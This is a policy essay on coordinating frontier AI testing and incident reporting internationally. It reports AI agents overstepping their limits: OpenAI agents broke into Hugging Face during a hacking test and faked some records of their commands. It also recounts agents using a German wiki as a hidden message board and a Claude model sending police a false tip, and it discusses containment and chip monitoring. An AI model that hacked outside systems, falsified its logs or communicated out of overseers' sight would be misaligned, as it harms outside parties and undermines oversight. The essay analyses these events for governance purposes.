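OpenAI's agents ran on two models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, was involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to a senator's letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better legal argument for not telling the Commission. A reporting duty shouldn't depend on whether a model is on sale, since that made no difference to Hugging Face.

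It is also doubtful whether California's law covers the incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The law's deception clause might apply, since the evaluation group METR found that agents had faked some records of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But someone would still have to show that this deception made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

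#### What came out later

METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, and METR published their findings on 26 August. The researchers mainly examined the period from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving. According to OpenAI's own report, an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance at the time.

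Officials still wanted more information in the autumn. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to safety information. The EU AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These may be among the requests the Commission had sent to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September.

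### The German wiki and the police tip

In two other cases, the developer disclosed the event well after it happened. Four independent researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI agents had used a German wiki for software developers as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

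Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. EFE and The Next Web understood him to mean a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, says that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki incident. Regnier isn't quoted as saying which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the Hugging Face intrusion. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third case, in which its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems.

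On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July, one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A false tip that nobody acted on would probably not count as a serious incident under any of the three laws, so Anthropic could largely choose when to disclose it.

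### What a shared reporting channel would have changed

Developers could be required to send incident reports to one international contact point, which would pass them to every participating government. In the Hugging Face case, this would have given other governments the same notice as the Commission, and a dated filing would have settled Benifei's complaint. Testers elsewhere could also have checked their own test environments sooner. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, has a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it gave no advance warning.

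A channel that was also open to victims might have done more. If Hugging Face had found the name of the OpenAI server by 16 July and could have circulated it to AI developers, OpenAI might have recognised it up to four days earlier. Those days could have been useful, because OpenAI's agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The earlier warning would not have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion was over by 13 July. An international channel would also not have helped with the warning signs of May and June, because OpenAI's own managers had missed their importance.

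Whether the wiki incident would have been reported depends largely on the definition of an incident. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points to the International Health Regulations, which set time limits for countries to report health threats, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents as models, but warns that harm from AI often lacks such clear boundaries. A reporting channel limited to serious harm would have excluded the wiki incident, while one for any unauthorised use of an outside system would have covered it, provided that OpenAI filed a report once it knew. In September, OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

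An international channel would have helped the Philadelphia police least, since they needed a prompt message from Anthropic more than a report to foreign governments. It is unclear how much of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done, and no reporting rule could have shortened that delay. Other developers and institutes would have benefited more, because a warning about tests with live internet access might have led them to check their own logs for similar actions.

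Mengesha expects companies to invest too little in this kind of coordination, because they bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. Secrecy would also be an obstacle, because a useful early report may describe a security hole that nobody has repaired yet. The US government might also want to see such a report before other countries do. In September, it reportedly asked developers to make British testers wait for new models.

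## Designs for internationally coordinated testing

A shared incident channel would let governments warn one another, but each would still test in its own way. Several designs would coordinate the tests themselves. Institutes could accept each other's results, or an international body could certify countries instead of models. American developers have mostly proposed an American tester whose lead other countries could choose to follow. A group of governments now wants an institution linked to the United Nations.

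One case can illustrate all of these designs. Suppose an American company is about to release a closed model, and a tester finds that a few hours of clever prompting will give a novice usable help with a pathogen.

### Mutual recognition among institutes

If ten institutes each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, its release would be delayed by 300 days, compared with 30 if nine of them accepted the tenth's results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to want something like the second arrangement, because they don't want to arrange access in a dozen ways or repeat tests that produce the same evidence. He also expects the institutes to specialise, so one might concentrate on reading models' internals while another studies biological misuse.

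In Belfield's view, the institutes would have a standard if they agreed on the best series of steps to test for a given danger and each country wrote those steps into its own rules. He doesn't discuss how an institute would know that its partners had followed the steps.

One possible model is chemical safety testing. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety studies on chemicals, provided that the laboratory followed agreed test methods and record-keeping rules. Government inspectors visit the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors. Members have to accept the data but not the conclusion, so one government can ban a pesticide and another can allow it after reading the same study.

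AI institutes could start recognising each other's measurements now, at least for the simpler tests, but they would need a common threshold before they could recognise each other's verdicts.

In the pathogen case, the institute that found the problem would send its results to the others, and each government would then use whatever powers it had. The consequences would still differ from country to country, as they do today, but every government would be reacting to the same evidence.

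The design has some weak points of its own:

- Developers would pick the most lenient institute, or the one with the fewest staff. The obvious remedy is to recognise only institutes that pass an inspection, but perhaps two or three would pass today, and the rest would be accepting results without ever supplying any.
- A chemical stays the same after the study, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. Members would need a rule for how much a model can change before the old result lapses, and nobody has a good one.
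- Some of the most important results are secret. The American threshold for hacking ability is classified, so a foreign government would have to accept that a model had passed without knowing what the test was.

Recognition also requires that partners be allowed to see the findings, and the September dispute over British access suggests that the White House might not always allow this.

### Certifying countries, as in aviation

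*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than test models. It would check whether each country supervises its AI developers properly. The idea comes from civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short.

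Aviation is the easiest of the three to follow. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, and each government certifies its own pilots, aircraft and airlines. The convention obliges Brazil to accept the licence of a Japanese pilot who lands in São Paulo, without re-examining the pilot, as long as Japan's requirements meet the minimum. ICAO then audits whether governments have the necessary laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether they routinely follow up on what the inspectors find.

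The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground an aeroplane or fine anyone, so other governments impose the penalties for failing to meet its standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's regulator no longer met ICAO standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the FAA restored the rating. This restriction gave the airlines a strong interest in having a competent regulator at home.

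In the AI version, national regulators, or firms they license, would do the testing. The international standard would set out what good oversight requires, such as a duty to test before release and a regulator with the staff to check that this happens. Auditors from the international body would visit the regulator and might ask to see the file on a particular model. A country that failed would lose its certificate, and members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country. They could also stop selling it specialised chips and other things developers need.

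American officials would therefore be responsible for the pathogen finding at first. The international body would step in only if they had no power to act on such findings or habitually ignored them.

Applying the scheme to today's governments gives odd results. Britain probably has the best testing institute in the world but might fail an audit, because no British law requires a test or lets anyone stop a release. China might do well because it makes providers of public chatbots wait for official clearance, though the tests behind that clearance have little to do with pathogens or hacking. The auditors would have to judge the content of the tests as well as the existence of a procedure, and they would then face the scientific disagreements that the institutes haven't resolved.

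The United States would be the hardest case. Its federal tests are voluntary, so it would be uncertified under any strict standard, and the other members would have to restrict trade with the country that supplies most of their AI. That dependence would make restrictions harder to impose than in aviation, where Mexico needed access to American airports far more than the United States needed access to Mexican ones.

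The trade ban has practical problems too. A customs officer can see which airline a plane belongs to, but not which AI model helped design a gearbox. A ban on goods whose supply chains include AI could now cover a large part of a country's exports, which makes the threat frightening but hard to believe. Open-weight models also don't pass through customs. Belfield adds that, unlike the nuclear system, the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies are not backed by a non-proliferation treaty. A country that ignores them loses business but keeps its access to the technology.

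### An American tester whose results others adopt

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a new standards body to test frontier models before release. A month earlier, the American government had shut foreigners out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea of a standards body within a day. Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions".

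Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it and the government oversees it. In his version, AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers and for deception and other risks from agents. It would exempt start-ups and academic systems but cover any frontier model, open or closed, from any country.

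Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would give the body influence abroad, because a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to take the American test, and a small country with no institute of its own could accept a pass as sufficient.

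The other proposals from American developers differ mainly on who has the last word.

| Proposal | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Industry-funded body under US government oversight | Not at first | Only after the tests become compulsory, and then only in the US |
| Altman, June and July 2026 | Not specified; countries would agree on guardrails in a US-led forum | Not specified | Not specified |
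| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Yes | No |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A federal agency modelled on the FAA | Yes | Yes, and the agency could reverse a release |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 summit in June that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI, and in July he argued in the Financial Times that the United States should lead it. His proposal is the most international of the four but also the vaguest, and it is much less detailed than OpenAI's plan for American law.

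Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines that plan provision by provision. CAISI would test every frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model untested. Khan points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and each test occupies a team for 30 days. CAISI would need to run 30 tests a year, which would take 900 days of work. Two teams working without a break could complete about 24 of them, so roughly one model in five would be released untested. In practice the share would be higher, because competitors tend to release models at about the same time.

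She also worries that state laws on frontier safety could be replaced before the methods for federal testing exist, which would leave a period with neither. OpenAI wants federal law to replace the state laws, and Congress could do that quickly. But there are no methods yet for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and CAISI would develop them together with the companies it measures.

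Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the opposite answer in an essay eight days later. His proposed agency would have the legal power to block a model that failed its tests. In the pathogen case, the agency could hold the model back until its developer repaired the safeguard. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would report the problem and the company would decide what to do. Under Hassabis's plan, the company would also decide until the second stage began.

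The White House has shown little interest in such an agency. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the American drug regulator.

#### Where an American tester would lose foreign trust

Other countries have often relied on American regulators, so the idea isn't far-fetched. For decades most aviation authorities largely accepted the FAA's judgement of a new Boeing. That ended in March 2019, when China and then the EU grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, while the FAA was still calling it safe. European officials later insisted on their own review before it could fly in Europe again. By then it had emerged that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. Other countries would from the start suspect a tester funded by AI companies of being similarly close to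 industry, whoever sat on its board.

Foreign governments would also have no say in the tests. TechCentral, a South African publication, notes that nothing in Hassabis's framework gives an African government a voice in decisions about which models reach its market. Foreign governments could repeat the tests themselves, but those able to do so would have less need of the American body.

Hassabis also did not explain how the body would obtain Chinese models. He wants the rules to apply to them, and the second stage would put pressure on Chinese companies with American customers. But the founder of Zhipu, now better known abroad as Z.ai, argues that security comes from broad access and releases his models openly, and passing an American test means little to a developer that gives its models away.

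The body would not restrain the White House either. A published protocol might have caught the problem with Fable 5 before launch and would have given Anthropic a known way to repair it afterwards, but the Commerce Department would still have had the power it used in June.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, is sceptical of voluntary compliance. According to TechCentral, he has noted that international bodies that oversee banking and combat money laundering worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Finra has the same advantage, since a broker it expels can no longer deal with the public. Hassabis hoped to have his body running before the end of 2026. In the meantime, Google signed the September accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

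### A UN-linked institution and the nuclear model

The most ambitious design would have an international institution set standards, verify that states and companies keep to them, and call governments together when a model's abilities cross a threshold. The leaders of Norway and Finland proposed this design in their appeal of 21 September. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

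The appeal doesn't go much beyond those three jobs. Belfield had worked out a similar institution in far more detail two years earlier, in a paper he finished in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. His International AI Agency would copy the IAEA's double mandate, which is to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. For AI, promotion would mean sharing skills, computing power and access to models, which he thinks would give countries that build no frontier models a reason to join.

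#### Who would inspect what

Belfield's agency, unlike the aviation-style body, would look at individual projects, including companies and the data centres where they train models. National institutes would still do most of the testing. The agency would turn their common practice into international standards, check that companies met them, and in time send its own auditors to run tests inside data centres.

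One proposal would have an international agency introduce its checks in stages. The agency would first check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and compare those policies with what institutes had found. It would then monitor chips remotely, and finally carry out physical inspections. The IAEA also grew gradually. Its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the 193 UN member states now belong to it.

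The remote monitoring is meant to reveal undeclared training runs. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing, and would have to compare this result with the owner's declarations.

Checking a small random sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. Suppose the run occupies 5% of the chips that a country's data centres have declared idle. If an auditor checks 100 of those chips at random, the chance of missing the run is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the run occupies only 1% of the chips, the chance of missing it is about 37%, and the auditor needs roughly 300 checks to bring that down to 5%. These figures assume that the owner hasn't passed the secret run off as ordinary work, and that the register of chips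 is complete, since the sample can't include chips in an unregistered data centre.

#### The penalty

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country without certified oversight could not import the most advanced chips. He compares it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives the IAEA's inspections much of their force. A company that ignored the rules could also lose its chips if its own government cooperated.

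The September appeal includes no penalty. When a model crossed the threshold, the institution would "convene states" for a meeting. In the pathogen case, a meeting might be useful because governments would hear about the problem together and could agree on what to ask of the developer. But it could also be a slow way to deal with a flaw that the company could repair within a day.

The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If an AI institution worked the same way, the United States and China, where nearly all of the major AI companies are based, could each veto action against their own developers.

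#### Compute, thresholds and stalled summits

Belfield's plan depends on frontier models needing enormous amounts of computing power. He writes that the scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that. The need was already falling when his paper came out. He puts GPT-4's training at 2×10^25 operations, and DeepSeek's V3, released three months after he finished the paper, took about a sixth as many. Inspectors who look for giant data centres would still find most of the leading models, but they could miss a strong one that comes a few months later and costs much less to train.

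Chips also give weak leverage over the United States, because export bans work on countries that have to import chips, and American companies design most of the advanced ones.

A capability threshold avoids the problem with computing power, but whether a model crosses it depends on how the model is tested. If the institution set its threshold at one-hour hacking tasks, for instance, the same model could fall below it when testers allowed few tokens and well above it when they allowed many. States would have to agree on the test before they could agree on the threshold, and then keep updating both.

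Belfield laid out five phases. Institutes have completed most of the first two by testing the generation of models that included GPT-5 and forming a network for joint exercises. The AI summits were supposed to complete the third by agreeing on thresholds and safeguards, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations left both out. The monitoring and inspections in the later phases therefore have no agreed rules to enforce. Belfield had warned, however, that the nuclear system took decades.

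### The appeals of autumn 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on and robustly enforce "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They didn't specify what the red lines should be, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* expected American opposition to prevent much from happening. The deadline is less than four weeks away. This autumn's appeals mostly asked for less, though they came from people with more power to act.

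#### The Finnish-Norwegian call of 21 September

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal around the opening of the UN General Assembly. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain and France are not represented, and only five of the Network's ten members are.

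The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" the institution described above.

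Asking companies for mandatory testing is strange because a company can only set rules for its own staff. Mandatory testing would take a law, which the leaders didn't promise to pass. Their statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Even a study that recommended no action would fully meet the third request.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call the same day. He encouraged experts from companies and safety institutes to work with the existing Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had just published its first thematic brief, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The panel assesses evidence but doesn't test models. The United States and China were absent from the call, but the day before it came out their senior officials had promised further talks of their own on AI safety, according to the Straits Times'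 *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He said the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws against developers (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

#### The scientists' letter of 13 October

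Three weeks later, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter about models that can hack. Reuters counted around 400 signatories in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the exact figure as 463, from 34 countries.

One proposal differs from the other designs because it is about containment, and it would apply to testers as much as to developers. Under it, anyone who builds, deploys or tests a model with serious hacking ability should by default "air gap" it, running it on computers with no connection to outside networks. An international body would then work out safer ways to give such models some access, for instance to the internet. The body would also keep a register of cases in which a model got out. Reporting those cases would be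 compulsory, and the reports would eventually become public.

Following the first recommendation would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion and the unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's own cyber tests. However, testers can't learn how an agent behaves on the real internet by using a sealed machine, and the model may easily recognise a simulated internet.

The letter does not bind even its signatories. The scientists admit that some of the failures had simple causes and call them "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Both sides could support better containment, but they would probably disagree about whether it requires an international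 body. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

#### The Paris Call of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants, some by video, and governments and companies signed a text at the end of the meeting. The "seven companies" mentioned in reports are those that took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten company signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed.

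Only six governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already joined the September call, so Macron added companies to that effort but hardly any countries. The heads of government of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the US Treasury secretary, but none of those four countries signed. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed either.

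Of the three appeals, the Paris Call is the most specific about testing. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control. They gave the Network a role in making methods and results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could for the first time compare different testers' results without guessing at the test settings.

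According to ABC Color's summary, developers also promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and want to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories would also strengthen early warnings of incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them, a cautious version of the register the scientists had asked for four weeks earlier.

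The standards would stay national. Companies are to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" allows a country to adopt another's standard but doesn't require it to, and none of the three appeals comes closer to mutual recognition.

The official versions of the text differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for results. The Canadian version omits verification. The omission could matter because verification is the part of any agreement that governments and companies find hardest to accept. But it may be only a drafting slip, and the word appears in a description of the discussion, not in a commitment.

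According to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*, there are no penalties or deadlines, and no international authority could order a company to suspend a model. In the pathogen case, the developer would have promised to let someone find the flaw and to be able to switch the model off. The developer would still decide whether to switch it off, unless its own government had the power to intervene.

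The next step may come from Britain, which signed neither this text nor the September call. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered UK AISI's help and intends to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges after the Paris meeting but added that states could monitor models in different ways, much as the governments at Bletchley had written three years earlier.

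## Arguments for and against coordinated testing

There are some good arguments both for and against Takaichi's suggestion that states could monitor models in different ways. The two sides often argue about different things, because "coordinated testing" can mean that governments share their findings, all use the same test, or all accept the same verdict on a model. A sound argument against a common verdict may not weaken the case for sharing findings.

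### Harm that crosses borders

A model built in one country can do damage in another, so no government can protect its people by testing only the models its own companies make. Each therefore depends partly on tests done elsewhere. The leaders behind the Finnish-Norwegian call make this argument, and Outlook India reports that the UN's scientific panel has described a possible loss of human control over AI as a collective-security concern. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, neither China nor the United States benefits, for example, if small groups gain biological abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

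This year's incidents, in which an American company's agents used a German wiki as a message board, seem to support the premise that AI risks cross borders. The best counterargument accepts this premise but denies that a common regime would help. In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, argues that nobody could check who was complying. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks from outside like running a weather forecast. The countries that signed up would test their models, but the dangerous model might come from a country that hadn't signed up.

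Koonin's point is a stronger argument against controls on training than against tests. A tester doesn't have to find the data centre if the developer later sells the model or gives it away. For example, CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 in the month it came out. They could not have assessed a model that a state trained in secret and kept for itself.

For a common pre-release test, timing is a more immediate problem than verification. Such a test would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident so far, which happened during an internal test, before any outside examination of a finished model would have begun. Because harm can cross borders, governments still have good reason to share warnings and agree on how to contain models under test.

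### The cost of repeating tests

Few people can test these models well, and each government that requires its own test takes up their time and the developer's. If one good test is enough, the others waste that time. CEPA warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. The CEPA author held a Google policy fellowship, and Google would be subject to those evaluations, but the shortage of experts is real. Virkkunen told TVN24 that models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes a high level of expertise and enough time. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million too little to assess models systematically and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year.

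Coordination would prevent little repeated testing for now. UK AISI and CAISI are the only institutes with a public record of regularly testing unreleased models, so full mutual recognition would spare a developer about one government test per model. The saving would grow if the EU AI Office and others started testing regularly too. Even then, sharing findings would prevent most of the repetition without the institutes having to agree on a verdict.

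### Competition to loosen the rules

Governments want AI investment, testing takes developers time and money, and developers can choose where to work and sell. Each government therefore has a reason to demand slightly less testing than its neighbours, and a common minimum would stop them from undercutting each other. Koonin opposes a global regime but accepts that developers are mobile, since he thinks a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate or release its models openly. A company can also punish a strict regulator without relocating, by withholding its models. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, say that several AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers.

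It is harder to show that this has happened with testing. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, Virkkunen was open to delaying parts of the AI Act in June 2025, under pressure from industry and the Trump administration. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes. But the duties for the most capable models, which include testing, kept their original date of August 2025.

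There is no clear case of a country relaxing a testing rule and a frontier developer then moving in. The United States offers a partial example. Worries about competitiveness weakened the June 2026 order, as Koonin recounts, but the aim was to keep American companies ahead of China's rather than to lure companies from abroad.

A common minimum standard for testing among European and Asian democracies might stop them from undercutting one another, but they don't seem to be doing that. It would not reduce the rivalry with China that shortened the American review, because the standard would not apply to China.

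### Countries that cannot test alone

Testing requires specialists, computing power and access to models. Most countries lack at least one of these, even though their citizens use the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, contains the widest recent survey of the problem. It looked for public evidence of preparedness in 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for safety research in 11, for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders in seven, and for controlling how models are deployed in five. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits.

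Thirteen of the 24 countries surveyed are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so the figures for the whole world are presumably worse. However, the survey measures published arrangements, so a skilled but secretive institute would score badly.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, made the political side of this argument in September, when he urged countries of the Global South to use their existing groupings to keep their concerns about AI from losing priority, according to Outlook India.

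However, a country can already read UK AISI's published evaluations for free, and joining a common regime would not make it less dependent. Without its own testers, it can't judge whether a foreign result is sound or investigate harms that foreign testers ignored, such as safeguards that fail in a local language. Reading for free also adds to the underinvestment that Mengesha expects. The argument for joining therefore strongly supports pooling money and training people, but it gives a poor country much less reason to accept someone else's verdict.

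### Tests that use secrets

One argument against coordinated testing is that states can never share the most important tests. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon compares the model's answers with what really works. States classify that knowledge and won't share it with rivals or even most allies. Sexton wants American reviewers to consult the intelligence agencies because whether a model is safe to release could depend on classified facts. McBride and Thierer make a similar point about commercial secrets. A government would need deep access to models, data and code to check whether a rival's models complied with an agreement, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant it.

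Governments could share the conclusions of their tests without sharing the test questions. An institute might tell its partners that novices got usable help with a pathogen after three hours of prompting a model, but not name the pathogen or reveal the prompts. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine such warnings going even to China when the risk was catastrophic.

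If an institute keeps its weapons tests secret, its partners have to take its warnings about a model on trust. They could build some of that trust by comparing results on harmless material. If two institutes run the same unclassified chemistry questions on the same open-weight model and get similar results, each has a little more reason to believe the other's secret results. Sharing warnings is harder between rivals, because a warning that a model can describe a dangerous method also confirms that the method works. Secrecy is therefore a nearly complete objection to a common weapons test, but only a partial objection to sharing results.

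### An unsettled science

Testers still disagree about basic choices, a sensible test setting can be out of date within a year, and international standards change slowly. Fixing a standard now would lock in a poor one and give false comfort to everyone who relied on it. Koonin also doubts that formal release tests would work well in any country, because the risks are broad, people use models in many ways, and development is fast.

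Mengesha cites evidence that uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments based on climate change, players had to together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Governments that can't say at what point a model becomes dangerous are in much the same position.

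The immaturity of testing science is an argument against national standards as well as international ones, yet governments have adopted national standards anyway. China specified the number of test questions and the pass rates in 2024. Slowness is a problem especially for international rules, but governments could limit the damage by giving any common method an expiry date of, say, one year. They could also start by standardising what testers report. Neither step would help an official who has to decide about a model next week, but officials already face that problem without international rules.

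### Two testers with the same blind spot

One argument against coordinated testing is that institutes that share a method, even a good one, also share its blind spots. Suppose two institutes each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they use the same method and always miss the same flaws, both miss it 30% of the time, so the second test adds nothing.

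Real testers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that neither institute looks for 20% of flaws, and that each independently misses one in eight of the others. Each then misses 30% of flaws, as before (20% plus an eighth of the remaining 80%). Together they miss about 21% (20% plus one sixty-fourth of the remaining 80%). Most of the benefit of the second tester is lost, even though the two still test for most flaws independently.

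Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards, and the EU's preference for several independent checks fits the same reasoning. However, a joint institute with both teams' staff and money might do better than either team alone. In the last example, it would outperform the two separate teams combined if it missed fewer than 21% of flaws. Independent testers also raise more false alarms. If two testers each wrongly fail 10% of safe models, 19% of safe models will fail at least one of the tests. That is tolerable if a bad result leads to discussion, but much less so if any one tester can stop a release.

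The calculation is an argument against relying on a single method, not against coordination. Institutes that never talk to each other can still choose the same popular benchmarks. Coordination lets them agree on different methods, such as one institute attacking a model's safeguards while another retrains the model to remove them.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

One example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which other regulators approved largely because the FAA had. When the FAA certified it in March 2017, the aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the responsible FAA officials didn't know. Faulty readings later triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which contributed to crashes that killed 346 people.

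The foreign approvals largely repeated one check, along with its blind spot, though they looked like extra checks. The European regulator's own review cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. That seems a short delay for a second opinion, compared with a grounding of about 20 months in the United States.

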